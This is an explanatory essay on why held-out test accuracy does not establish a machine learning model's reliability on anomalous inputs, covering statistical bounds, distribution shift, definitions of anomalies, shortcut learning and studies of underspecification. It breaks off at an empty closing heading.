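# Reliability of machine learning on anomalous inputs, and why test accuracy does not establish it

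## What a held-out test measures and what makes an input anomalous

Machine learning produces computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of having people write their rules by hand. The program, or model, takes an input such as an image and returns an output such as a diagnosis. People usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of answers it gets right on examples that its developers set aside during training. Accuracy is easy to measure and compare between models, but it is much less clear what it establishes about unusual inputs, such as a scan from a faulty machine or one showing a disease that nobody thought to include in the examples. Even a few such inputs can matter a great deal where a wrong answer injures someone.

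Suppose a hospital has 60,000 chest X-rays, and a radiologist has labeled each film "healthy" or "pneumonia". The hospital fits a model to 50,000 of the films, the training data, by adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs agree with the labels. It keeps the other 10,000, the test data, out of this process. All 60,000 pairs of film and label are assumed to be random draws from one probability distribution, the training distribution. This distribution is like a very large deck of cards, with common sorts of film on many cards and rare sorts on few.

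Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, define a model's accuracy as the probability that it gives the right label for a fresh pair from that distribution. Nobody can observe this probability directly, so the hospital estimates it with the held-out accuracy, the share of the 10,000 test films that the model labels correctly. The hospital cannot use the training films for this estimate, because a program that merely stored every training film with its label would score 100% on them and could only guess the label of the next patient's film (*Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*). Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now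 justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the previous best score on a shared test set.

### The guarantee

Each test film works like the toss of a coin that lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability, the true accuracy. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far the share of heads can stray from that probability:

P(|measured − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

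Here n is the number of test films and ε is the margin of error. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n). For n = 10,000, that is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136. So with 95% confidence, the accuracy measured on 10,000 test films is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. If the hospital measures 97.2%, it can estimate that the true accuracy is between about 95.8% and 98.6%.

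The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so the hospital needs four times as many films to halve it. For a margin of one point, the two-sided formula above requires about 18,400 examples. Dive into Deep Learning gives roughly 15,000 because it bounds only the chance of erring in one direction. Both figures are cautious because they allow for the worst case, a model that is right half the time. For a model near 97% accuracy, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about a third of a point.

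The guarantee does not depend on the model's size, its internal workings or how the hospital trained it, so it applies equally well to a neural network that nobody can explain. It does require independent tosses, so five films of the same patient do not count as five tosses. Guarantees from training data alone are much weaker. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows why Hoeffding's inequality fails when applied to the training films. Those films determined the model, so they are not fresh tosses, and the inequality then yields only a statement about the training error.

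Grote and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the test films. A particular draw may be unrepresentative, and you couldn't tell from the score. With 10,000 films that is a small worry, but two other conditions cause more trouble.

### Two conditions

The first is that the test set did not guide the choice of model. If the hospital prepares T models in advance and tests them all, *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) gives an adjusted bound, which multiplies the right-hand side by T. The margin grows modestly, from 1.4 points for one model to 1.8 for 20 models and 2.3 for 1,000. But if the hospital adjusts the second model in light of the first one's score, the second model depends on the test films and the bound no longer applies.

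In an extreme case, someone who knows nothing about X-rays could get a perfect test score through repeated submissions. They submit a list of 10,000 guesses, note the score, flip one guess and submit again. The score rises or falls by 0.0001, which reveals the correct label for that film. Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, reports scores to five decimal places, so the change would be visible. Repeating this for every film produces a perfect list after about 10,000 submissions.

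A milder version of this can happen without cheating. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) lists ordinary practices that reuse a held-out set in this way, including tuning training settings and repeatedly entering the ImageNet image recognition competition. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes how scores on the public leaderboard keep rising while true performance does not. In practice, the damage seems smaller than the worst case allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes this to the similarity between submitted models, which means that testing a thousand of them has the effect of testing far fewer. In principle, the problem can always be remedied by collecting new test films and using them only once.

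There is no such remedy for the other condition, that the inputs in deployment come from the same distribution as the test data. If next year's patients differ from last year's, testing on another 10,000 films from last year will only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on last year's patients. According to Grote and colleagues, statistical learning theory provides no guarantees in this case. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, note that developers often make this "closed-world assumption" anyway, and that vehicles and robots do not work in a closed world.

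### Shifts in the distribution

The condition can fail for the stream of inputs as a whole. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs or labels in deployment and in training. Write x for the film and y for its label. The standard classification then depends on which part of the joint distribution has moved:

- In a covariate shift, the inputs p(x) change while the relation of label to input, p(y|x), stays the same. The hospital buys a scanner with higher contrast, and a given film still deserves the same diagnosis.
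- In a label shift, the frequencies p(y) change while the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common, and it looks as it always did.
- In a concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. The radiologists adopt a stricter criterion, and films that used to count as pneumonia no longer do.

Lecture notes on distribution shift from the University of Pennsylvania connect label shift to the direction of causation. A disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, so it makes sense to assume that the disease's appearance stays constant while its frequency varies. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatry has revised over time, as an example of concept shift. Grote and colleagues cite COVID-19, because many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated.

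Label shift can make a test score misleading even when no input is anomalous. Suppose the model recognises 90% of pneumonia films and 98% of healthy ones, and pneumonia makes up 10% of the test data. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.98, or 97.2%. If an outbreak raises the share of pneumonia films to 40%, accuracy falls to 94.8%. That is below the hospital's calculated interval of 95.8% to 98.6%, even though every film in the outbreak resembles thousands in the training data.

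### Single anomalous inputs

An anomalous input, or anomaly, is a single input that differs from those in the training and test data in a way that matters for the task. The difference has to matter because every input differs from every other in some respect. For example, a new style of name tag in the corner of a chest film has no bearing on the lungs, so it doesn't make the film anomalous. A model may still react to the tag if it has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label only in the training data.

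Anomalies and shifts can occur separately. The outbreak above was a shift without anomalies. An anomaly can also occur without a shift. Some people have their heart on the right side of the chest, and their films look very unlike the rest. If such films turn up once in 10,000 both before and after deployment, there has been no shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) also separate the two in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, noting that an outlier may come from a thinly populated region of the training distribution and need not indicate any shift.

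Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count five research fields that have closely related aims but developed in isolation and define their problems slightly differently. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) reserves "anomaly" for samples from a different distribution, such as a zebra among horses, and uses "outlier" for an improbable sample from the same distribution, such as a very unusual horse. The distinction is sensible for someone building a detector, but someone asking whether a test score covers an input has reason to be concerned about both, so a wider use of "anomaly" that includes outliers suits that question better.

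Four kinds of anomaly recur in the literature, and they fail the X-ray model in different ways.

A heart on the right side of the chest is rare but in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the training distribution. It has a correct label, which the model could in principle have learned with enough examples.

A corrupted input is an ordinary input that was damaged before it reached the model. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, mountings that loosen and vibrate, and software that treats Fahrenheit readings as Celsius. A hospital example is an X-ray with a band of noise across it. Li and colleagues describe corruptions as preserving the label, because a patient with pneumonia still has it however the detector distorts the image. But an X-ray can be so overexposed that no radiologist could diagnose the patient from it, and then it makes little sense to blame the model for a wrong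 answer.

A new class is a kind of thing for which the model has no label. If the patient has a collapsed lung, the model can return only "healthy" or "pneumonia", and both are wrong. Li and colleagues describe a model that has learned only to tell cars from trucks and is given a picture of a dog. It may confidently return "truck", because the features that separate trucks from cars may match some features of the dog. Whether an input belongs to a new class depends on how the developers chose the labels. If the hospital had used "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the second label would have been correct for the collapsed lung, although the model might have been no better at choosing it.

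An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered on purpose to make the model fail. The change can be too small for a person to notice, so a film that looks like any other pneumonia film can make the model return "healthy". Such a film fits the definition of an anomaly awkwardly, since it looks like the training data. Grote and colleagues report the prevailing explanation, which is that models use features that predict the label but that people cannot perceive, and the attacker changes those. The film then differs from the training films in a way that the radiologist cannot see but that determines the model's output. Broken detectors turn up at some natural rate, whereas an attacker who has found one film that works can send it every day. Lau's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Characterizing anomalies for reliable machine learning*, makes attacks a central case because the situations that produce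 anomalies are often the ones where safety and security are at stake.

### Cases that strain the definition

Suppose that exactly one of the 50,000 training films shows pneumonia from a rare fungus, which leaves a pattern unlike the usual one. This film is in-distribution by construction, but a model learns very little from one example. If such films really occur once in 50,000, there is also an 82% chance that a test set of 10,000 contains none. The next fungal film is therefore in-distribution, yet the hospital has effectively not checked how the model handles films like it. It seems right to call that film an anomaly. This makes the term a matter of degree, because the film would be less anomalous after five earlier examples than after one, and clearly not anomalous after five hundred, with no exact cutoff in between.

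An input can also be anomalous because it combines familiar features in an unusual way. *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding* (2023) borrows an example from earlier work on perception: fire hydrants and mailboxes are both common on North American streets, but a fire hydrant on top of a mailbox is not. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) asks whether the feature pair (B, B) counts as out-of-distribution if training covered only (A, A), (A, B) and (B, A), even when the model handles (B, B) well. In the hospital, the films may include adults with and without pacemakers and children without them, but no child with one. A pacemaker covers a larger part of a small chest, so the combination matters for the task, and a film of a child with a pacemaker is an anomaly even if the model handles it well.

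In a third case, two distributions could both have produced the input. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use two bell curves with the same centre. Training values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and other values come from a much narrower one, say with standard deviation 0.1. A value of exactly 0 is the most typical value under both, so the value alone cannot show which one it came from. The best anyone can do is compare how concentrated each source's values are around 0. The narrow source is ten times as dense there, so if 1% of all values come from it, the probability that this one did is about 9%.

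The hospital meets this case whenever it receives a film from another hospital with the same scanner and similar patients. The film is technically out-of-distribution because it comes from a different source, but it looks like thousands of training films, and there is no reason to expect trouble with it. Much confusion comes from using "out-of-distribution", which describes where an input came from, to mean "anomalous", which describes what the input is like.

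Models trained on a large part of the web raise a more basic difficulty, because nobody can state their training distribution. Developers collected what they could reach, filtered it, and mixed it in proportions they chose. They can hold out random pages and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error on pages from the same collection, but a clinic learns almost nothing from that bound about how the model will perform on its X-rays. The clinic usually cannot find out whether the training data included similar X-rays, or even the ones it uses as a test, in which case a good score might reflect memorisation. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal criticise the standard definition of out-of-distribution data, which requires only that two distributions differ, and separate four meanings: data from transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They worry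 that people will report progress on "out-of-distribution" data in general when it holds for only one of these. The standard definition is hard to apply to a web-trained model at all, because one of the two distributions it compares is unknown.

### Why low density does not define an anomaly

Estimating the density of the training data at every point gives a natural way to define exactly which inputs are unlike that data. An input is anomalous if its density falls below a threshold, which might be set so that 95% of the training distribution lies above it. The idea is old and intuitive, since anomalies should occur where the training data are sparse.

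Eric Nalisnick and colleagues fitted density models to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then applied them to SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Unexpectedly, the house numbers received higher densities than new photographs of animals and vehicles. Zhang and Wischik argue that this should not have been surprising. In their example of the two bell curves, values from the narrow curve cluster around the peak of the wide training curve, so their average density under the training curve is higher than that of the training data. Intuition is even less reliable in high dimensions, where nearly all draws from a bell curve lie in a thin shell some way from the centre, even though the density is highest at the centre.

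One could hope that better density models, or a cleverer threshold, would fix this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that a perfect model would not. Their argument rests on a textbook fact: density is probability per unit of whatever scale one measures on, so it changes when the scale does. If f converts the old coordinates to new ones and can be undone, then

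new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |determinant of the derivative of f at x|

In one dimension, the divisor is the slope of f, so density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

Which inputs count as low-density outliers can depend on how the data is stored. Let x be the average brightness of a film, between 0 and 1, and suppose its density is 2x, so bright films are common and dark ones rare. A dark film at 0.1 has density 0.2 and a bright one at 0.9 has density 1.8, so the dark film is the outlier. Suppose the hospital's software instead stores the cube of the brightness, which loses no information because the cube root recovers the original value. The slope of x³ is 3x², so the new density is 2x ÷ 3x², or 2/(3x). That is about 6.7 for the dark film and 0.74 for the bright one, so the bright film is now the outlier. If the software stored the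 square, the density would be 2x ÷ 2x, which is 1 for every film, and there would be no outliers.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this holds generally. A suitable change of coordinates turns practically any continuous distribution into a uniform one. Another can give each point any chosen density, provided the chosen values all stay above some fixed positive minimum, by stretching a single coordinate by the right amount at each point. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. So even agreeing that the data should follow a standard bell curve would not determine which inputs are outliers.

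They also construct an image in which nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and a few are a particular dark grey. Most people would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times as large as the range for white, so black and white pixels have the same density, and a density rule flags only the dark grey ones.

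The argument against using low density to define anomalies depends on Le Lan and Dinh's principle that, with unlimited data, whether an input is an anomaly should not depend on how it is encoded. One objection is that some encodings are natural. Zhang and Wischik consider low density a reasonable test for outliers, and object only to using it to tell two distributions apart. Relying on a natural encoding seems reasonable for a quantity like body temperature, since doctors have good reasons to care about equal steps on the thermometer. It is hard to defend for images, because pixel values depend on decisions about sensors, contrast and compression that nobody made with anomalies in mind. Some facts do hold in every coordinate system. An input that the training distribution could never produce always has density zero, and the probability of a whole region stays the same, although someone has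 to choose the region's boundary. The proofs also cover only continuous inputs. Arbitrary choices about how to split up words cause the same problem for text, but showing this takes a separate construction.

Comparing two densities, as in the example of the value 0, avoids the problem. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same number, which cancels in the ratio. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the highest probability outcome can be out of distribution* gives an example with dice. An unbroken run of sixes looks wrong to an observer even when it is more probable than any other single sequence, because cheating explains it so much better. The ratio requires a second distribution, which is a guess about what anomalies look like, and methods for detecting anomalies differ largely in how they make that guess. As a definition of an anomaly, the ratio is therefore incomplete,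 because an input is anomalous only compared with an alternative that someone has to choose.

### Anomalies relative to an operational domain

It is more honest to state the human choice openly by defining an operational domain, the range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Safety engineers already use this idea for vehicles and aircraft. For the X-ray model, the domain might be front-view images, taken on one of four listed scanners, of standing patients over 18 whose doctors suspect a chest infection. An input is then anomalous if it falls outside this domain, or inside it but in a part that the training and test data barely cover.

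Hodge and colleagues draw a map of this kind and illustrate it with a traffic sign detector. A Chinese sign is outside the domain of a car for the European market. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the data cover that area too thinly. They also describe a sign that was in the data but that the model failed to learn because of how its developers tuned the training. This is a fault in the model, and the sign is not anomalous.

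Most of the hard cases become easier. The fungal pneumonia and the film from the other hospital are both inside the domain, but the pneumonia is an anomaly because it is thinly covered, while the film is well covered and so is not. If the model was trained on web data, the clinic can state a domain for its own use without knowing anything about the training distribution, and judge coverage by the test films it has collected itself. This approach uses a list of properties such as age, posture and type of scanner rather than a density over pixels, so a radiologist can dispute the list.

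The approach has weaknesses. *Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (2023) points out that a specification can give ordinary software clear boundaries, but such boundaries are hard to define for image classifiers. A list of conditions also contains only what the people who wrote it thought of, and a film can satisfy every item and still be bizarre. Hodge and colleagues note that if a car is supposed to drive anywhere, its domain is the whole world, and nothing lies outside it. If the domain is narrow, a developer could keep redrawing it after each failure until all the failures fall outside. The domain therefore has to be fixed before the results come in, for much the same reason that the test set must not guide the choice of model.

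*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, rather than by a distribution or domain. A monitor should then flag every other input as "out-of-model-scope". This is the right target for someone who wants to intercept errors, and it means that a different network would need a different monitor. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the same term differently in aviation. It defines an input as out of scope if the model's internal representation lacks the features on which its landing estimate has been shown to rely, even if the picture looks valid and the output is confident.

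Neither version can serve as the definition of an anomaly. Under the first, an ordinary film that the model misreads would count as anomalous, while an image from a collapsed detector that the model happened to read correctly would not. Accuracy on anomalies would also be zero for every model by definition, so there would be nothing to measure. Under the second, the same film could be anomalous for one network and ordinary for another. To find out how well a model does on anomalies, the hospital has to identify them from the stated domain and the data before it looks at the model's answers.

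## Whether test accuracy carries over to anomalous inputs

Finding anomalies and paying a radiologist to label them is expensive, so the hospital would like to infer from its 97.2% that the model will also do well on them. A short argument says that it can't:

1. A held-out test constrains a model only on the kinds of input that the test contains.
2. Many different models do equally well on those inputs.
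3. These models give different answers on other inputs.
4. So a high held-out score leaves open which of these models the hospital has, and how it will behave on other inputs.

The first premise is close to trivial. The hospital's films include no child with a pacemaker, so a programmer could make the model answer "healthy" for every such child without changing its test score. This also shows that models with equal scores can behave differently. But nobody would make that edit, and the argument should worry the hospital only if ordinary training produces models that differ in this way. Researchers have found evidence for and against this.

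### A cause and a shortcut

Suppose half the films show pneumonia and a model can use two features, the shadow that the infection casts on the lung and a letter E in the corner of the film. Technicians put the E on films from the emergency department, where most patients who get a chest X-ray have pneumonia. Each feature matches the label on 95% of films, and the two features' mismatches are independent. A model that uses only the shadow and a model that uses only the letter both score 95% on the test. They disagree on about 950 of the 10,000 test films, but each is right on about half of those, so their scores are the same.

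Then a software update starts printing the letter on films at random. The shadow model still scores 95%, while the letter model drops to 50%. A model could also use both features, following the letter on a share w of films and the shadow on the rest. It would score 95% on the test for any w, but 95 − 45w percent after the update, so a model that scores 95% on the test could score anywhere from 50% to 95% afterward. Researchers use the term "shortcut learning" for a model's reliance on a feature like the letter.

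The drop in accuracy is worse if the letter matches the label on 98% of films and the shadow still matches on 95%. The mixed model then scores 95 + 3w percent on the test and 95 − 45w percent after the update, so each extra point on the test lowers accuracy after the update by 15 points. A hospital that picks the model with the best test score therefore picks the worst one for the new conditions. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a similar case with models that learn from data. A model that uses only an object's shape, the real cause of the label, gets about 85% everywhere. When colour agrees with the label 98% of the time in training, a model trained in the ordinary way gets nearly 99% on the training data, but 14% on data where colour nearly always points to the wrong label.

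D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. When the letter is the better predictor, they call the failure structural, because scoring well on the test conflicts with using the right feature. When the features predict equally well, there is no conflict, and the training procedure is underspecified, meaning that it could return many models with equivalent held-out performance. Experiments can distinguish the two by comparing models that went through identical training. The models should fail in the same way if conflict is the only cause, but they can fail differently by chance if the procedure is underspecified.

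Two versions of an epidemic model can fit the same early data and predict very different peaks. A standard model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so data from the first weeks determine only this difference. With β = 1.3 and D = 1 the rate is 0.3 a day, and with β = 0.4 and D = 10 it is also 0.3, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, the first version has about 3% of the population infected at once and the second about 40%. More data from the same early weeks would not settle which is right.

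### Identical training, different failures

To see whether this happens in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on the ImageNet photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting values. The team also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. They then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs deliberately changed or chosen to differ from the training data. Some used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

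| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

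The ResNet copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but their performance varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Test accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would perform better on damaged images, since the confidence interval for every correlation between the two included zero. There was therefore no evidence that choosing the copy with the best test accuracy would have been better than choosing one at random.

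This supports the argument, but the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Average accuracy on pixelated images fell by 56 points, while the copies typically differed from one another by two or three, so most of the drop was common to all fifty. On ObjectNet the copies had nearly equal accuracy, but any two gave different answers on 51% of the photographs, compared with about 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement is expected, because models that are mostly wrong can give many different wrong answers.

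D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. They tested the versions on 287 pictures from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The versions differed more on these pictures than on the 3,712 ordinary test pictures, and by more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the versions also produced probabilities that were about equally reliable for the four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability for the new one. A clinic that had bought one of these two versions and then switched to the new camera could not have told from the original test which one it had.

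Structural failures also occur in medicine. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a model for detecting collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube into the chest, so many of the training images showed patients who already had one, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Undiagnosed patients don't have a tube yet, so a model that relies on it will tend to miss the people who need the diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knew that the image doesn't show, and if so, a model has to use the ink to get the best possible test score.

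### Accuracy on the line

If models with similar test scores generally went their separate ways on new data, rankings of models would fall apart whenever somebody collected a new test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried this with ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They followed the original recipes as closely as they could, with the same sources of images and the same instructions for the people who labelled them. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

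CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a gain of more than one point on the new test. If a decade of reusing the old test sets had merely fitted models to them, one would expect smaller gains on the new tests than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder.

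The slopes also seem to show that better models are more robust, but this depends on whether one compares the drop in accuracy or the relative increase in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, a loss of only about 3 points, while the weakest model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Someone worried about injuries has reason to look at errors, which nearly tripled for the best model, from 1.6% to 4.5%, but did not quite double for the weakest.

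Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended this to more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data and on a second distribution, and plotted one against the other. They scaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so small gains near 100% take up more room than the same gains near 50%.

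The points fell very close to straight lines. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on the new ImageNet test, 0.990 for 790 models on CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite photographs from later years. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data only moved it along the line. For these shifts, the third premise of the argument is close to false, because models that people train in practice differ little in accuracy on the shifted data if they have the same held-out accuracy.

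Miller's results are compatible with those from the fifty copies of ResNet-50, partly because the two studies compared different ranges of models. Miller's models went from poor to excellent, and the better ones nearly always did better on both tests. D'Amour's copies all had practically the same held-out accuracy, so a line relating accuracy on the two tests would leave the differences between them unexplained. How much a line leaves unexplained depends on the shift. With an R² of 0.996, the typical distance from the line is only about 6% of the overall spread between models.

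The Camelyon17 dataset contains slides of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. It includes a test on slides from a hospital that is absent from the training data and that prepares and photographs tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on this test. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Randomly altering the training images, a common way of making models more robust, reduced it but did not eliminate it.

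### Lines that slope the wrong way

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same tissue slides in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed and retrained each one's last layer for one to ten passes through the training data, repeating this with ten further seeds. Among the retrained versions of almost every network, those with slightly higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer when they added models trained with a penalty that pushes them to rely on different features from one another. They also found inverse relations, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

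They offer a reason why earlier studies missed this trade-off. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks in one plot, the downward trend vanished and a vertical line appeared, like one in an earlier large study. Whether a plot shows a trade-off therefore depends partly on which models it includes. Researchers commonly choose models by held-out accuracy, which discards the ones that would have revealed the trade-off.

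The example with the letter can produce all of these patterns. If models differ mainly in how well they read the shadow, those that score higher on the test also score higher after the update, and the line rises. If they differ in how much they use a letter that is exactly as good as the shadow, the line is vertical. If the letter is better than the shadow during training, the line falls. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can also make the line fall, even without a shortcut.

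On many benchmarks, though, models with higher test accuracy also have higher accuracy on a second distribution. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this happens because shortcuts still work on most of these benchmarks. Suppose the hospital tests its models at a second hospital, which also prints an E on emergency films. The letter model scores 95% there too, so the test doesn't show that it relies on the letter. A benchmark exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the label reverses or becomes much weaker in the second distribution. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* shows that benchmarks where such links reverse lack a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies.

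*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed to cope with new distributions on seven datasets and found that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. If relying on shortcuts never lowers accuracy on these datasets, a method that avoids shortcuts would not score higher, which would explain the result.

Benchmarks that show a linear trend between test accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can be misspecified for one purpose and still be good for another. The satellite photographs are a fair test of how satellite models will perform in later years, but they are poor evidence that the models avoid shortcuts, because a model full of shortcuts could pass. One could still argue that if shortcuts survive most real changes, they are mostly harmless. For average accuracy under ordinary changes, this seems largely right.

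Models with higher accuracy on held-out data can also do better on new data overall, yet do worse for particular groups of patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with some abnormality from those without, using films from four collections and testing on a fifth. Over all 71,433 films in the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their held-out accuracy. The researchers then used an algorithm to find films on which the correlation was as low as possible, and checked the result on models that the search had not used. On a subset of 55,000 films, about 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher held-out accuracy tended to do worse on those films. The overall correlation was still high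 because the other 16,000 or so films outweighed them.

An algorithm searched for this subset, and random subsets kept the positive correlation, so the negative correlation should not be expected in the next thousand patients. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images. But the search did not simply collect hard or mislabelled films, because the most frequently misclassified ones gave correlations near zero. The chest X-ray subset also had more patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung. The model with the best test score might be a poor choice for a clinic that specialised in those patients.

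Testing for a shortcut usually requires someone to think of it first. The hospital can shuffle the letter E once somebody has noticed it, but this kind of test is impossible for cues that people cannot see. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the lack of practical methods for preventing, or at least detecting, shortcut learning as an open research gap.

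### Language models and altered questions

Developers often test language models on exam questions, and a natural stress test is to alter those questions. A tester might take a medical question that the model answers correctly and change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name, or replace the correct option with "none of the above", which should change the answer. If the model fails the altered version, its original score depended partly on something other than medical knowledge. D'Amour and colleagues call comparisons of matched inputs like these contrastive evaluations.

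D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, on deciding which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. The copies scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on the held-out test. The researchers then used altered sentences that contained a profession, a gendered pronoun and enough information to settle the answer without any stereotype. They measured how closely each copy's answers followed the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so copies within half a point of each other on the held-out test relied on the stereotype to quite different degrees.

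The problem persists in newer language models. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that use a language model to detect malicious prompts. Its stricter test leaves an entire dataset out of training instead of holding out a few prompts from every dataset. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, scores were 8.4 percentage points lower on this test, probably because a classifier can do well on familiar datasets by recognising which one a prompt came from. Seven standard remedies, one of them tried on a different model, changed accuracy on the left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Inside the network, the signals that identify the dataset overlap with those that mark a prompt as malicious, so removing one damages the other. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models may well have a smaller gap. The BiT results suggest some caution about this, because the larger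 network did far better on damaged images on average but its copies still differed.

Language models that rank higher on one mathematics test also tend to rank higher on others. *Benchmark^2* (2026) compares how different tests rank the same language models, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between a 2024 mathematics competition and other mathematics tests, τ was about 0.62 to 0.71. If there are no ties, two tests with a τ in that range put 81% to 86% of pairs of models in the same order. This is useful for choosing a model for mathematics, but the order is still reversed for 14% to 19% of pairs.

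Scores on two stress tests tend to correlate even if the tests have little else in common, because stronger models do better on most things. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore subtracts the part of each stress-test score that ordinary accuracy predicts, and correlates what is left. Without a step like this, success on questions with altered names is weak evidence about success on questions with altered options. The copies of ResNet-50 allow a similar comparison because their ordinary accuracy was almost the same. Their scores on different kinds of image damage were only weakly related.

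Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on both images and text from the web on the subsets that had produced negative correlations, and found positive correlations, from 0.62 to 1.00. They don't count this as robustness, because the models may have had all of these public datasets in their training data, or none of them. In either case, the comparison is no longer between familiar and unfamiliar data.

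### From a line to an anomaly

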